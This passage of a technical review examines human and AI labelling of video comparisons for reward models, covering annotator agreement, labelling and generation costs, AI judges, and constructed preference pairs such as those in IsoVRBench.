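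They also measured agreement differently. Lian and colleagues counted how often single labels matched. Zhao and colleagues first merged each expert's comparisons into a ranking. Each painting took part in about 24 comparisons per quality, so one careless answer hardly changed the ranking, and two experts could disagree about many close pairs and still produce similar rankings. This is not the whole explanation, because comparisons still did better when the researchers gave both methods the same number of judgements.

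Studies of text have found results similar to those for the paintings. Zhao and colleagues cite research on machine translation in which annotators agreed more when they compared two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one.

Comparisons still lack a fixed scale, so Zhao and colleagues combined them with ratings. They fixed the paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on at their rated level, and used the comparisons to order the others. They then converted the comparisons into scores by two methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 points on the five-point scale with the fixed paintings, and by 0.28 without them.

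### Training the annotators

People can also disagree because they understand the question differently. One annotator may count a flickering background as poor visual quality, while another counts it as poor motion. Zhang and colleagues tested how much instruction helps by having people compare videos from five generators on six questions. Five annotators, whom the researchers had recruited themselves, saw only a short definition of each question. Five others first worked through detailed guidelines, which gave two or three aspects to consider for each question and an analysed example for each aspect.

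The table shows how far the members of each group agreed among themselves. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can be read like kappa. (In the test by Lian and colleagues, the two measures differed by less than 0.01.)

| Question | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Motion quality | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Video quality | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Consistency over time | 0.18 | 0.29 |
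| Text alignment | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Personal preference | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Ethics and fairness | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Training the annotators raised their agreement on every question and roughly doubled it for motion quality. Agreement rose less for personal preference, where the researchers had told annotators to rely more on their own taste.

The researchers also hired experienced crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Their agreement with the other annotators on motion quality was 0.09 when those annotators were untrained and 0.34 when they were trained. The trained group also ranked the five generators in the same order as the crowdworkers, which the untrained group did not. The crowdworkers had studied the same guidelines as the trained group, so some of this improvement only reflects shared definitions. Ordinary viewers, who have never seen the guidelines, may care about other things.

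Even the trained annotators reached agreement of only 0.24 to 0.34 on the four main questions about the videos. Some teams keep training annotators until agreement stops rising, as Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) did for *Reward Lightning*. Their five professional annotators judged a trial batch of 200 pairs, discussed their disagreements, and repeated the process. During the main work, 5% of the pairs were attention checks, and the researchers discarded all data from anyone who failed them. On 1,000 pairs set aside for checking, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.68.

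### Does the medium explain the differences?

The published figures don't show the lower agreement on video that we would expect if it were simply harder to judge than text. The estimated kappa for the text comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues in 2022 was about 0.45, and the kappas for video in the table below range from 0.18 to 0.80.

The highest agreement comes from Wang and colleagues, who had people compare clips from eight generators on 15 detailed qualities, such as flicker or the amount of camera movement. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves and kept only those they could judge confidently. Three other people then labelled 50 examples for each quality, and agreement among all the labels had a kappa of 0.80. Because the researchers had already removed the difficult pairs, this figure measures agreement on clear cases.

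Li, He and colleagues (2026) report the lowest agreement, in *IsoVRBench*. They trained one video generator in three slightly different ways and had people compare the results for 80 prompts. Annotators labelled each of the 240 pairs three times. Two labels for the same pair matched 59.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.18.

| Study | What people judged | Possible answers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
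| Wang and colleagues | Video pairs, clear cases only | 4 | not reported | 0.80 |
| Cheng and colleagues | Video pairs, after repeated training | 3 | not reported | 0.68 |
| Lian and colleagues | Single videos | 2 | 77% | 0.49 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Text answers | 2 | 73% | about 0.45 |
| Lian and colleagues | Video pairs | probably 4 or more | 55% | 0.35 |
| Li and colleagues | Video pairs from three similar generators | 2 | 59% | 0.18 |

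Agreement on text varies too. Zhang and colleagues mention a study in which people who rated the coherence of computer-generated text reached only 0.14.

How close the two outputs are explains part of the spread. The best evidence comes from *IsoVRBench*, which also had people judge pairs with much more obvious differences. In these pairs, one clip either was a deliberately worsened version of the other, for example with its segments in the wrong order, or came from a weaker generator. People chose the intended clip in 347 of 360 cases (96.4%), even though they could also call a tie. Two people who each match the intended answer that often must agree with each other at least 93% of the time, compared with 59% in the study's other test, which also used video. The questions differed somewhat, since people judged the constructed pairs on a particular quality such as motion.

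Even among the three similar generators, agreement was lowest for the pair that split the votes most evenly, 54.6% to 45.4%. Labels matched 55.8% of the time for that pair, compared with 59.2% and 63.3% for the other two pairs.

But how close two clips are in quality does not fully explain how far annotators agree. Cheng and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.68 with pairs in which both clips came from the same generator and differed only in their starting noise. Zhang and colleagues used five generators, one of which was clearly better than the rest, yet their trained annotators reached no more than 0.34. Two clips from one generator can differ greatly in quality, for example if one shows a malformed hand, but if closeness alone mattered, one would expect Zhang and colleagues to have found the higher agreement.

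The way Cheng and colleagues derived their labels probably raised agreement. Annotators rated each clip from 1 to 3 on text alignment, motion and visual quality instead of choosing between the clips directly. A formula added up the ratings, with the first two counting double, and a pair was a tie if the totals differed by 1 point or less. Clips that differ only by a single step in visual quality are therefore tied, so two annotators who disagree about that step still produce the same label. The researchers also removed pairs with severe faults, such as black screens, and pairs in which neither clip was at least acceptable on all three dimensions.

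Text and video projects differ in all these respects, and none of these studies had the same people judge both. Clear differences between outputs, careful selection of pairs and repeated training of annotators can each raise agreement a good deal. Within video, their combined effect is larger than any gap between video and text in these figures. Kappa alone is therefore a poor measure of how well a team's annotators worked.

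### How accurate a reward model can be

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any reward model can score when developers test it against their labels. A simple calculation gives an idea of the limit. Suppose every pair has a right answer, there are no ties, and each annotator finds the right answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

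agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Annotators agreed on 73% of the text comparisons by Ouyang and colleagues. If annotators err independently and at the same rate, each picks the right answer about 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. A reward model that always picked the right answer would then have a measured accuracy of 84%, because 16% of the labels would be wrong. For the three similar generators in *IsoVRBench*, the same calculation gives a measured accuracy of 72%.

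The 84% is a best case, because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard. Suppose instead that 46% of the pairs are so obvious that everyone gets them right, and that people guess on the other 54%. They would agree on all the obvious pairs and half of the others, so agreement would still be 73%, but each annotator would be right only 73% of the time. Real data lies between these two extremes, so the limit is between 73% and 84%.

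The remedy depends on which extreme is closer to the truth. If each annotator is right 84% of the time on every pair, the majority of three annotators is right 93% of the time, so paying for more labels per pair is worthwhile. If people are guessing on half the pairs, the majority vote on those pairs is still a guess, and the limit stays at 73%.

The calculation also fails when annotators make the same mistakes. Annotators who share the motion bias that DenseDPO describes will agree with each other on wrong labels, and their high agreement will make the labels look more accurate than they are.

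Differences of taste cause a deeper problem, because then there is no right answer to find. Suppose 84% of viewers truly prefer clip A and 16% truly prefer clip B. Two viewers will agree 73% of the time, as before, but nobody has made a mistake, and more labels would only confirm that most people prefer A. Or suppose half the viewers like realistic footage, the other half like a painted look, and each viewer is perfectly consistent. Agreement on pairs that differ in style would be 50%, which the formula would equate with everyone guessing. A reward model that gives each clip a single score could predict no more than 50% of these choices, while one that took each viewer's taste as input could predict them all.

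The results from *IsoVRBench* allow a rough check on whether annotators were guessing. In each of the three rounds of labelling, annotators compared every pair of the three clips for a prompt, so their choices could form a cycle. If they had guessed on some prompts and found the others obvious, 59.4% agreement would mean they guessed on about four fifths of the prompts. Guesses form a cycle a quarter of the time, so about 20% of the triples should have been cyclic. Li and colleagues found cycles in only 5 of 240, or 2%.

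The choices within each round therefore followed a consistent order, and the disagreement came from differences in that order between rounds. Differences in taste would lead to this pattern. So would first impressions, if a viewer overlooks a fault in one clip and then favours that clip in both of its comparisons. Developers could distinguish between these explanations by showing the same people the same clips a few weeks later, since tastes should mostly last that long but viewers might notice a fault they had missed.

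## What a comparison costs

Asking three people to judge each pair instead of one triples the labelling cost. Researchers who build video datasets often cite the cost of human labels as their reason for not using them. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024) called this cost "prohibitively high" in *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* and had an AI model rate 54,000 clips instead. Whether video labels cost more than text labels depends on how long the outputs are and on what the developer pays to generate them.

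### The cost of one usable label

A developer has to pay annotators for their time and pay for the computing power that generates both outputs. Some pairs yield nothing, for instance because annotators call a tie or because one clip is a black screen, but they cost as much as the others. The cost of one usable label is therefore

cost = (n × t × w + g) / k

where n is the number of annotators per pair, t is the time each of them takes, w is their wage, g is the cost of generating both outputs, and k is the share of pairs the developer keeps. Suppose three annotators each spend a minute on a pair and earn $12 an hour. Their work costs $0.60. If generating the two outputs costs $0.20 and the developer keeps 80% of the pairs, each usable label costs $0.80/0.8, or $1.00.

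The formula leaves out fixed costs, such as writing guidelines and training annotators, and the fees that crowdwork platforms charge.

### How long people take over text

Long answers take minutes to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 wrote deliberately difficult questions about news articles, Wikipedia pages, Yelp reviews and research papers, and a smaller language model answered each question twice. Annotators took an average of 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to choose the better answer.

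Annotators can compare two short chat replies in less than a minute. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators read conversations of three to five turns and compared two possible replies, with "neutral" as a third option. They took 57 seconds on average to judge which reply was more helpful and 56 seconds to judge which was more harmless.

The sevenfold difference comes mostly from the amount and difficulty of the reading, but the researchers also measured time differently. He and colleagues subtracted every idle pause of more than 30 seconds, which may have removed time people spent reading long replies without touching the mouse. CH-Wang and colleagues only left out items with unusual times, to reduce the effect of breaks.

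Both teams also asked annotators to explain their choices, but the extra time this took differed greatly. CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight the passages they liked or disliked and tick boxes to say why. This raised the time per pair by only 9%, from 419 to 455 seconds, probably because the annotators had already done the slow work of reading and thinking. In the study by He and colleagues, annotators watched a replay of their own session afterwards and explained their decisions aloud. That took another 275 to 309 seconds per item, about five times as long as the judgement itself.

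The highlighted passages can also provide more training data. CH-Wang and colleagues had the language model rewrite each disliked passage in turn, and treated every rewrite as better than the version before it. Answers had an average of 4.7 disliked passages, so one annotated pair can yield about 10 training pairs, at 44 seconds of human time per training pair. People rated a model trained on the rewrites 169 Elo points above one trained on the ordinary comparisons, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, but the margin of error was wide. The model had also first been trained directly on the finished rewrites, so the extra pairs may not account for the whole gain.

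### Prices for images and video

For images, a common figure is $0.05 per comparison. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) used it in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* to estimate that the 959,000 labels in the second version of Pick-a-Pic would cost $47,950. The rate is an assumption, and probably nobody paid it, since the people who chose between the images were using a free web application. At $8 an hour, $0.05 pays for 22.5 seconds of work, which seems plausible for a quick comparison of two images.

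Karthik and colleagues put the cost of making 232,000 images with four generators at about $186, or less than a tenth of a cent each. At these rates, labelling a pair of images costs about 30 times as much as generating it.

*TC-Bench* (2024) provides the best-documented price for judging generated video. The benchmark tests whether generators can show a change over time, such as a pink chameleon turning green. Crowdworkers watched one clip and rated, from 1 to 5, whether the change happened and how well the clip matched the prompt overall. Each rating task paid $0.35 and took about 40 seconds, or about $31.50 an hour. The 16-frame clips lasted only two seconds, so workers spent most of that time reading the prompt, deciding, and perhaps watching again.

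Three people rated each of about 900 clips, and the researchers discarded those with widely differing ratings, which left 817. This cost $1,134, or $1.39 per usable clip. At $0.35 each, 2,700 tasks come to $945. The total is exactly 20% higher, which would fit Amazon Mechanical Turk's commission.

Pay per task is a poor guide to the work involved. Zhang and colleagues, who compared trained and untrained annotators for their T2VHE evaluation protocol, paid workers on the same platform $0.05 per task. A task was apparently one pair of videos with all six questions, because 76 workers averaged 131 tasks each, or about five workers for each of the 2,000 pairs. That pay is a seventh of what the *TC-Bench* workers earned per task, for what looks like a larger task.

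More detailed questions take longer to answer. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 people marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style footage and labelled each event normal or abnormal. They took 190 seconds per video on average, or 146 seconds when a program suggested events for them to correct.

None of these is a measured time for comparing two generated videos, so the budget below needs an estimate. Suppose an annotator spends 15 seconds reading the prompt and getting started, watches each clip twice, and spends 10 seconds on each question. One two-second clip with two questions would take 15 + 4 + 20 = 39 seconds, close to the 40 seconds in *TC-Bench*. Two five-second clips with the usual three questions would take 15 + 20 + 30 = 65 seconds. The split between reading, watching and deciding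 is a guess, because the *TC-Bench* figure supports only the total.

Generating the clips costs more than judging them. Shabot, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models*, put the price of a five-second video at about $0.85. This includes $0.10 for a starting image and $0.75 for the video, which the commercial generator Seedance 2.0 produces at $0.15 per second. A generator that works from text alone doesn't need the image, so a pair of clips would cost $1.50 at the same rate.

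### Two budgets for 10,000 labels

The table compares 10,000 usable labels for long text answers with 10,000 for five-second videos.

| | Two long text answers | Two five-second videos |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 3 | 3 |
| Time per annotator | 419 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Hourly wage | $8 | $8 |
| Labelling one pair | $2.79 | $0.43 |
| Generating one pair | $0.02 | $1.50 |
| Share of pairs kept | 70% | 70% |
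| Cost per usable label | $4.02 | $2.76 |
| Total for 10,000 labels | $40,200 | $27,600 |

Both budgets assume three annotators per pair, as in VideoReward, and a wage of $8 an hour. That wage is the minimum recommended by Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and Shabot and colleagues use it as a conservative estimate. Both budgets also assume that 70% of pairs are kept, because 31% of the helpfulness judgements that He and colleagues collected were neutral. The share of pairs without a winner might differ with three annotators, and ties may be more or less common in video, but using 70% for both keeps the comparison simple.

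The cost of generating text is for two answers of 1,000 tokens each, based on a 3,000-token document. At the discounted prices Shabot and colleagues paid for GPT-5.2 ($0.875 per million tokens read and $7 per million written), the pair costs just under two cents. The video budget is based on the assumption that every clip is new and appears in only one pair.

A developer has to generate and label about 14,300 pairs to end up with 10,000 labels. This takes about 5,000 hours of human work for text and 770 for video. Labelling makes up 99% of the cost for text and 22% for video.

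Video is cheaper here because the text is long and difficult. If annotators compared pairs of short chat replies at 57 seconds per pair, and generating each pair cost one cent, 10,000 labels would cost about $5,600. The video labels would then cost about five times as much, almost entirely because of generation, since the 65 seconds of work per video pair costs nearly the same as the 57 seconds per chat pair.

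Higher wages raise the cost of long text more than the cost of video. At the $31.50 an hour that the *TC-Bench* workers earned, the text budget rises to about $157,000 and the video budget to $46,000. Professional annotators may well cost more than the $8 minimum, so the first comparison probably understates the cost of long answers.

Discarded pairs also raise the cost of each usable label. In the DenseDPO study, about two thirds of the independently generated pairs ended in ties. If a developer could keep only a third of the pairs, 10,000 video labels would cost $58,000, and each discarded pair would waste $1.50 in generation costs as well as the annotators' time.

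Reusing clips across pairs cuts the cost of generation. VideoReward used about 0.6 clips per pair, compared with two in the budget above. At that ratio, generation would cost $0.45 per pair and the total would fall to about $12,500, though the pairs would be less varied.

Developers who run their own generators may also pay much less than list price. Shabot and colleagues count $0.10 for one commercial image, about 125 times what Karthik and colleagues calculate for one of theirs. The images came from different generators, so this doesn't show what a developer would save on the same output. If video generation cost a tenth of the list price, the video budget would be about $8,300, not much more than the budget for short chats.

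These rates help in judging the complaint about prohibitive costs. Wu, Huang and colleagues had their AI model rate each clip from 1 to 5 on two questions, nearly the same task that the *TC-Bench* workers did for $0.35 a clip. At that rate, having one person rate each of the 54,000 clips would cost $18,900, and using three people per clip would cost $56,700, before platform fees. A university group might well find this prohibitive, but it would probably be a small expense for a company training a commercial video generator.

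### How clip length changes the cost

People can skim a text or stop reading an answer that is obviously wrong. A clip takes as long to watch as it lasts, and an annotator who skips ahead may miss a hand that deforms for half a second. Under the assumptions above, an annotator who watches both clips twice needs

t = 45 + 4L seconds

where L is the length of each clip in seconds. The 45 seconds cover reading the prompt and answering three questions. If the annotator watches each clip once for every question, the time rises to 45 + 6L.

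| Length of each clip | Time, two viewings | Time, three viewings | Generating the pair | Cost per usable label, two viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 65 seconds | 75 seconds | $1.50 | $2.76 |
| 10 seconds | 85 seconds | 105 seconds | $3.00 | $5.10 |
| 30 seconds | 165 seconds | 225 seconds | $9.00 | $14.43 |
| 60 seconds | 285 seconds | 405 seconds | $18.00 | $28.43 |

Doubling the length of each clip from 5 to 10 seconds adds only 20 seconds of work, because the annotator spends most of the time reading and deciding. With one-minute clips, watching takes up 84% of the time. Playing both clips side by side would halve the viewing time, but the annotator could easily miss a fault in one while looking at the other.

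An annotator takes 419 seconds to compare long text answers, and comparing two clips takes that long only when each lasts about a minute and a half. The total cost passes that of text when clips are just under eight seconds long, because each extra second adds $0.30 to the cost of generating a pair and less than $0.03 to the cost of having three people judge it. This assumes a constant price per second, but a generator that can keep a scene consistent for a minute might cost more.

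Asking fewer questions saves annotators' time but barely lowers the total cost. Asking one question instead of three about a pair of five-second clips cuts the time from 65 to 45 seconds, less than for a short chat, but lowers the cost per usable label only from $2.76 to $2.57. At these prices, a developer who has already paid for a pair of clips may as well ask several questions about it. The same reasoning favours DenseDPO's segment labels, since using 10,000 pairs instead of 30,000 would save $30,000 in generation costs at the list price.

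### Labelling only some of the pairs

Developers can also cut costs by leaving some pairs unlabelled, as T2VHE does to rank generators. Zhang and colleagues had five generators each make one clip for each of 200 prompts. They then paired all the clips made for the same prompt, which gave 10 pairs per prompt and 2,000 in all.

A program first scored each clip on seven measures, including flicker, smoothness of motion and image quality, and added up the results. It then sorted the prompts by how similar their clips' scores were, with the most similar first. Annotators started by labelling 200 pairs from the top of this list, where the scores were least useful for choosing the better clip.

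The program estimated each generator's strength from these labels, using a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties. It then worked through the remaining pairs in batches of 80 and randomly dropped some, mostly those from generators of very different strength. As written, the rule makes the chance of dropping a pair fall exponentially as the difference in strength grows, which would drop pairs from the closest generators most often, but the pairs that were dropped fit the opposite rule. The program updated its estimates every five batches, and labelling stopped once the ranking on all six questions had stayed the same five times in a row.

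Each annotator labelled an average of 1,068 of the 2,000 pairs (53%), which produced the same ranking of the generators as labelling every pair. In simulations with two to four of the generators, the number of labels needed grew almost in proportion to the number of generators, and much more slowly than the number of possible pairs.

The saving depends heavily on one generator, Gen2, being much better than the others. Gen2 took part in 40% of all pairs but about three quarters of the dropped ones. Once its lead was clear, confirming it again would have added little, although its exact score remained less certain than the others'. With five equally good generators, the program would drop few, if any, pairs, and the ranking would take longer to settle.

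Ranking generators also takes less information than training a reward model. If Gen2 almost always beats Latte, another of the five, one more win hardly changes the ranking. But a reward model has to learn which features of a clip make people prefer it, and that extra pair may contain a kind of fault missing from the rest of the training data. Two generators of very different overall strength can also produce clips that are hard to choose between. T2VHE's result therefore doesn't show that a developer could train an equally good reward model on half the labels.

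The automatic scores also affect which subjects people judge. Scores were often close for clips of food and architecture and further apart for vehicles, scenery and animals, so food and architecture were overrepresented in the first 200 pairs. A reward model trained mainly on such pairs would have fewer examples of moving animals and vehicles to learn from. People may also disagree most about pairs with close scores, in which case each pair would need more annotators.

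Even if the method worked as well for a reward model, it would reduce the cost of labelling but not of generation, because the program needs finished clips to compute its automatic scores. In the video budget above, skipping 47% of the labelling would save about $2,900 out of $27,600.

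## Labels that do not come from annotators

Developers can also label pairs without human annotators, either by having an AI model choose between two outputs or by constructing pairs in which they already know which side is better, for example by damaging a copy of a clip. The model's choices may differ from people's. A constructed pair usually has the right label, but the damage may look nothing like the faults that real generators produce.

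### Language models as judges of text

A language model judging text receives the prompt, both answers and instructions on what to look for. *MT-Bench*, a 2023 study, found that strong models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) cites this result but adds that even the best LLM judges differ systematically from people.

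Language model judges have known biases related to an answer's position and length, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) tries to switch off both inside the model. A simpler check for position bias is to ask twice with the answers swapped. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which has a language model compare websites, does this for every pair. Swapping doesn't help with length bias because it changes only the order of the answers.

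In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the expert majority 75.3% of the time, and Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9%. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, probably because Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the more popular side more often. A majority vote of three AI judges agreed with the expert majority only 69.2% of the time, so adding judges did not cancel out their errors. With 100 samples, though, each of these percentages could be off by eight or nine points.

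### Video judges in 2024

Early results for video were mixed. For SafeSora, Dai and colleagues showed frames from pairs of clips to GPT-4o and compared its choices with those of their crowdworkers. Agreement was low on overall preference and on the four narrower qualities, and it moved towards 50% as the researchers added frames. It was even lower for qualities that depend on time, such as informativeness. GPT-4o agreed closely with people about which clips were harmful, probably because one frame is usually enough to tell.

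Wu, Huang and colleagues were more hopeful. GPT-4V, an earlier model, agreed with human labels on 69.65% of video comparisons. They considered this close to the roughly 70% agreement between human annotators, but that figure comes from studies of text and images, not from the same videos. The test also covered only how well a clip matches its prompt, which a few frames can often show. Accuracy peaked at eight frames per clip and fell at ten, so, as in SafeSora, more frames did not always help.

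They then trained one reward model on GPT-4V's labels and another on existing human labels. On three sets of human-labelled videos, the average accuracy was 66.4% with the AI labels, 65.8% with the human labels and 67.5% with both. This shows that a judge that makes many errors can still provide useful training data. It doesn't show that an AI label is as useful as a human one, because there were 135,000 AI labels and at most 92,000 human ones.

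### Judging one second at a time

For DenseDPO, Wu and colleagues tested whether shorter clips help OpenAI's o3 judge video, since too many frames may confuse a judge. They used their matched pairs, in which both clips follow the same real video. They gave o3 eight frames per second from each clip and asked which had fewer faults, such as extra fingers or melting objects. Asking in both orders and recording a tie if the answers differed raised accuracy on short segments by about 10%.

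On whole five-second clips, o3 agreed with people 53% of the time, excluding pairs that people called ties. On one-second segments, it agreed 70% of the time. When the researchers had o3 judge each second separately and took a majority vote, agreement on whole clips rose to 71%. VisionReward, which is trained on human preferences, reached 72% on the segments but 62% on whole clips.

If one clip were better in all five segments and o3 judged each segment correctly 70% of the time, independently, a majority vote would be right 84% of the time. The actual vote did worse, but the better clip often changed from one second to the next, so the votes could differ even without any errors. o3 may also have made the same mistake in several segments of a clip.

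The researchers then trained the video generator on labels from different sources. The table gives the results on the 128 prompts with difficult motion, again scored by VisionReward.

| Source of the labels | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward, whole clips | 0.785 | 0.347 | 0.521 | 0.622 |
| o3, whole clips | 0.759 | 0.284 | 0.506 | 0.621 |
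| o3, one-second segments | 0.842 | 0.368 | 0.598 | 0.672 |
| People, one-second segments | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

Segment labels from o3 came close to human ones, but o3 labelled all 55,000 pairs, while people labelled only 10,000. With five segments per pair, each judged in two orders, o3's labelling takes about 550,000 requests.

The method works only with matched pairs. One second is also too short for some actions, and o3 still misjudged complex movements such as cartwheels and tennis strokes.

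### Checking the judge's labels

For WorldReward, Wang and colleagues split videos into short sections, each covering four camera commands. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two versions of each section, chose which followed the commands better and which had better visual quality, and wrote down its reasons. The researchers gave it the starting picture, an overview showing the start, middle and end of each movement, and a close comparison for each command, but not every frame.

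An agent based on GPT-5.5 then checked the labels. It looked at the overview first and opened the detailed comparisons where it needed them. It revised 42.1% of the labelled sections, but two thirds of these revisions changed only the written reasons. It changed at least one winner in about 14% of all sections, and an overall winner in about 4%. People reviewed revised sections and confirmed 87% of the changes.

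To see what each step added, the researchers trained a reward model on the labels after each step and tested it on 760 video pairs labelled by people. The figures are averages over camera control, appearance and motion, with ties counted as a possible answer.

| Source of the judgement | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging directly | 68.9% |
| Reward model trained on Gemini's labels | 68.7% |
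| The same, after GPT-5.5's revisions | 75.9% |
| The same, after human review | 77.3% |

Wang and colleagues credit the checking for most of the gain. Another explanation is that GPT-5.5 is the better judge, since it averaged 74.5% when it judged the pairs directly. Having it label everything from the start might have worked nearly as well, but the researchers did not test this. Human review added only 1.4 points, but it covered only sections that the agent had revised, so reviewers did not see any mistakes that both AI models made.

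### How far recent judges agree with people

Model judges have improved since 2024, but published agreement rates depend heavily on the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the majority of three people on 92% of 600 video pairs in *VideoGen-Agent* (2026), and with the majority of five on 88% of 300 pairs in *Loupe* (2026). In *VBVR-Pro* (2026), it agreed with people only 52% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 54% of the time.

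Much of this gap may come from how the studies measured agreement. The first two compared the judge with a majority vote and made it choose a side whenever its scores for the clips tied. *VBVR-Pro* compared it with individual votes and allowed four answers, which lowers agreement for people and judges alike. The human ceiling in that test was 77%, so the judges still fell well short of people. The studies also used different clips and questions. A developer who wants to use a judge as an annotator therefore needs to test it on a sample of their own pairs.

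Agreement also varies with what the judge has to know. In *VideoGen-Agent*, it ranged from 72% to 100% across six kinds of task and was lowest for procedural knowledge, or knowing how to do something. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), a video judge agreed with people on 69% to 80% of pairs, depending on the subject and skill, and did best on puzzles with explicit rules.

### Making a pair with a known winner

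Developers have tried constructing preference pairs for text without a judge, for instance by inserting errors into a good answer. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) warns that reward models trained on such pairs often do poorly on other data. They tend to learn the typical differences between edited and original answers rather than what makes an answer good.

For video, *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025) proposes using a real video as the winner and a reversed, shuffled or noisy copy as the loser. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also uses real videos as winners, but pairs them with generated clips. It gives an example in which three clips for the same prompt all show badly distorted limbs, so annotators struggle to pick a winner. Using a real video as the winner solves that problem. However, real and generated videos may differ in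 many ways unrelated to the fault, and there is no real footage of imaginary subjects such as dragons.

In *IsoVRBench*, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington and Meta start instead from a generated clip, the anchor, and make a worse version of it in one of eight ways, called interventions. To check the labels, they had people compare 45 pairs per intervention. The last column of the table shows how often people preferred the anchor on the quality in question, with ties allowed.

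| Intervention | How the researchers make the worse clip | Quality it should lower | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Shuffle | Cut the anchor into six segments and reorder them so that none stays in place | Motion | 100% |
| Frame Hold | Keep 8 to 12 frames and hold each until the next, so that the clip stutters | Motion | 93% |
| Motion Re-gen | Keep 8 or 12 frames and generate new motion between them | Motion | 100% |
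| Attribute Edit | Change or remove one detail in the prompt, but judge the result against the original prompt | Text alignment | 98% |
| Reduced Steps | Use 8 denoising steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |
| Aligned Weak Gen | Have a weaker generator continue from the anchor's first frame | Overall | 98% |
| Weak Gen (5B) | Give the prompt to the same weaker generator, which has 5 billion parameters | Overall | 98% |
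| Weakest Gen (1.3B) | Give the prompt to a generator with 1.3 billion parameters | Overall | 100% |

Raters also saw 64 pairs of identical clips and called all of them ties, so they were not just guessing which clip the researchers had damaged.

### The three conditions

One of Li and colleagues' three conditions for a good intervention is that people can see the change and prefer the anchor. The last column of the table shows whether they do. This condition limits which clips are suitable. Shuffling a nearly still landscape changes very little, so they shuffled only clips with a lot of motion, which left 23% of the anchors for training.

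The change must also be confined to one property, which was hard to check by asking people about whole videos. When raters compared the visual quality of anchors and Motion Re-gen clips, they favoured the anchor in 17 of the 20 pairs where they saw a difference. When they compared single frames from 17 pairs, they never favoured the anchor. In a further test with the most different frames from 45 clips, raters judged 41 pairs equal and split three to one on the rest. The bad motion had apparently lowered their opinion of how the whole clips looked, which suggests that asking about motion and visual quality separately does not make the answers fully independent. The three interventions that change the generator are deliberate exceptions to this condition, because a weaker generator can make everything worse at once.

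Finally, the worse clip has to look like something a generator might produce. Otherwise, a reward model can learn to detect the editing method, much as the generator in the DenseDPO study apparently learned to detect unequal noise levels. Li and colleagues report human tests of the first two conditions but not of this third one. The shuffled clips seem least likely to meet it, since they contain five abrupt jumps between segments.

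### Training on constructed pairs

The researchers made 20,000 training pairs with each intervention, or 160,000 in total, and trained a reward model called IsoVRM-Q2 on them. It has the same backbone, Qwen2-VL-2B, and the same design as VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues trained on a somewhat larger set of human comparisons. The researchers made a second model, IsoVRM-VR, by training VideoReward further on the constructed pairs. The table shows how often each model agreed with people on four sets of generated videos, leaving out ties.

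| Test set | Pairs | VideoReward (human labels) | IsoVRM-Q2 (constructed pairs) | IsoVRM-VR (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2, trained without human preference labels, beat VideoReward on VBench-2.0 and trailed it on the other three sets. The deficit on MJ-Bench-Video, which looks the largest, amounts to only six pairs. Training on both sources gave the best result on VBench-2.0, made almost no difference on VideoGen-RewardBench and still scored below VideoReward on GenAI-Bench. In a separate test, people preferred videos from generators trained with either new reward model to videos from a generator trained with VideoReward.

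The gain on VBench-2.0 is probably related to which generators' videos VideoReward was trained on. Two of the four generators in that test, Sora and HunyuanVideo, were absent from its training data. VideoReward underrated both and overrated the other two. People preferred Sora's clip in 62% of its comparisons, but VideoReward scored it higher in only 48%. Four generators are too few to rule out coincidence, but the pattern suggests that VideoReward had partly learned which generators usually win.

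Five of the eight interventions use the same generator for both clips, so a reward model cannot learn a ranking of generators from them. These five also provided most of the benefit. When the researchers dropped the pairs with weaker generators, IsoVRM-Q2 lost 0.5 to 1.9 points on the three test sets they tried.

The new models also appear to have learned to recognise the interventions themselves. On new prompts, both chose the anchor at least 99% of the time for six of the eight interventions, including Reduced Steps, where people chose it only 84% of the time. The models must therefore detect traces of the shorter denoising process that some viewers don't notice or don't mind. The results on human-labelled videos show that the models learned more than this, but a high score on familiar interventions is a poor measure of how well a reward model predicts what people like.

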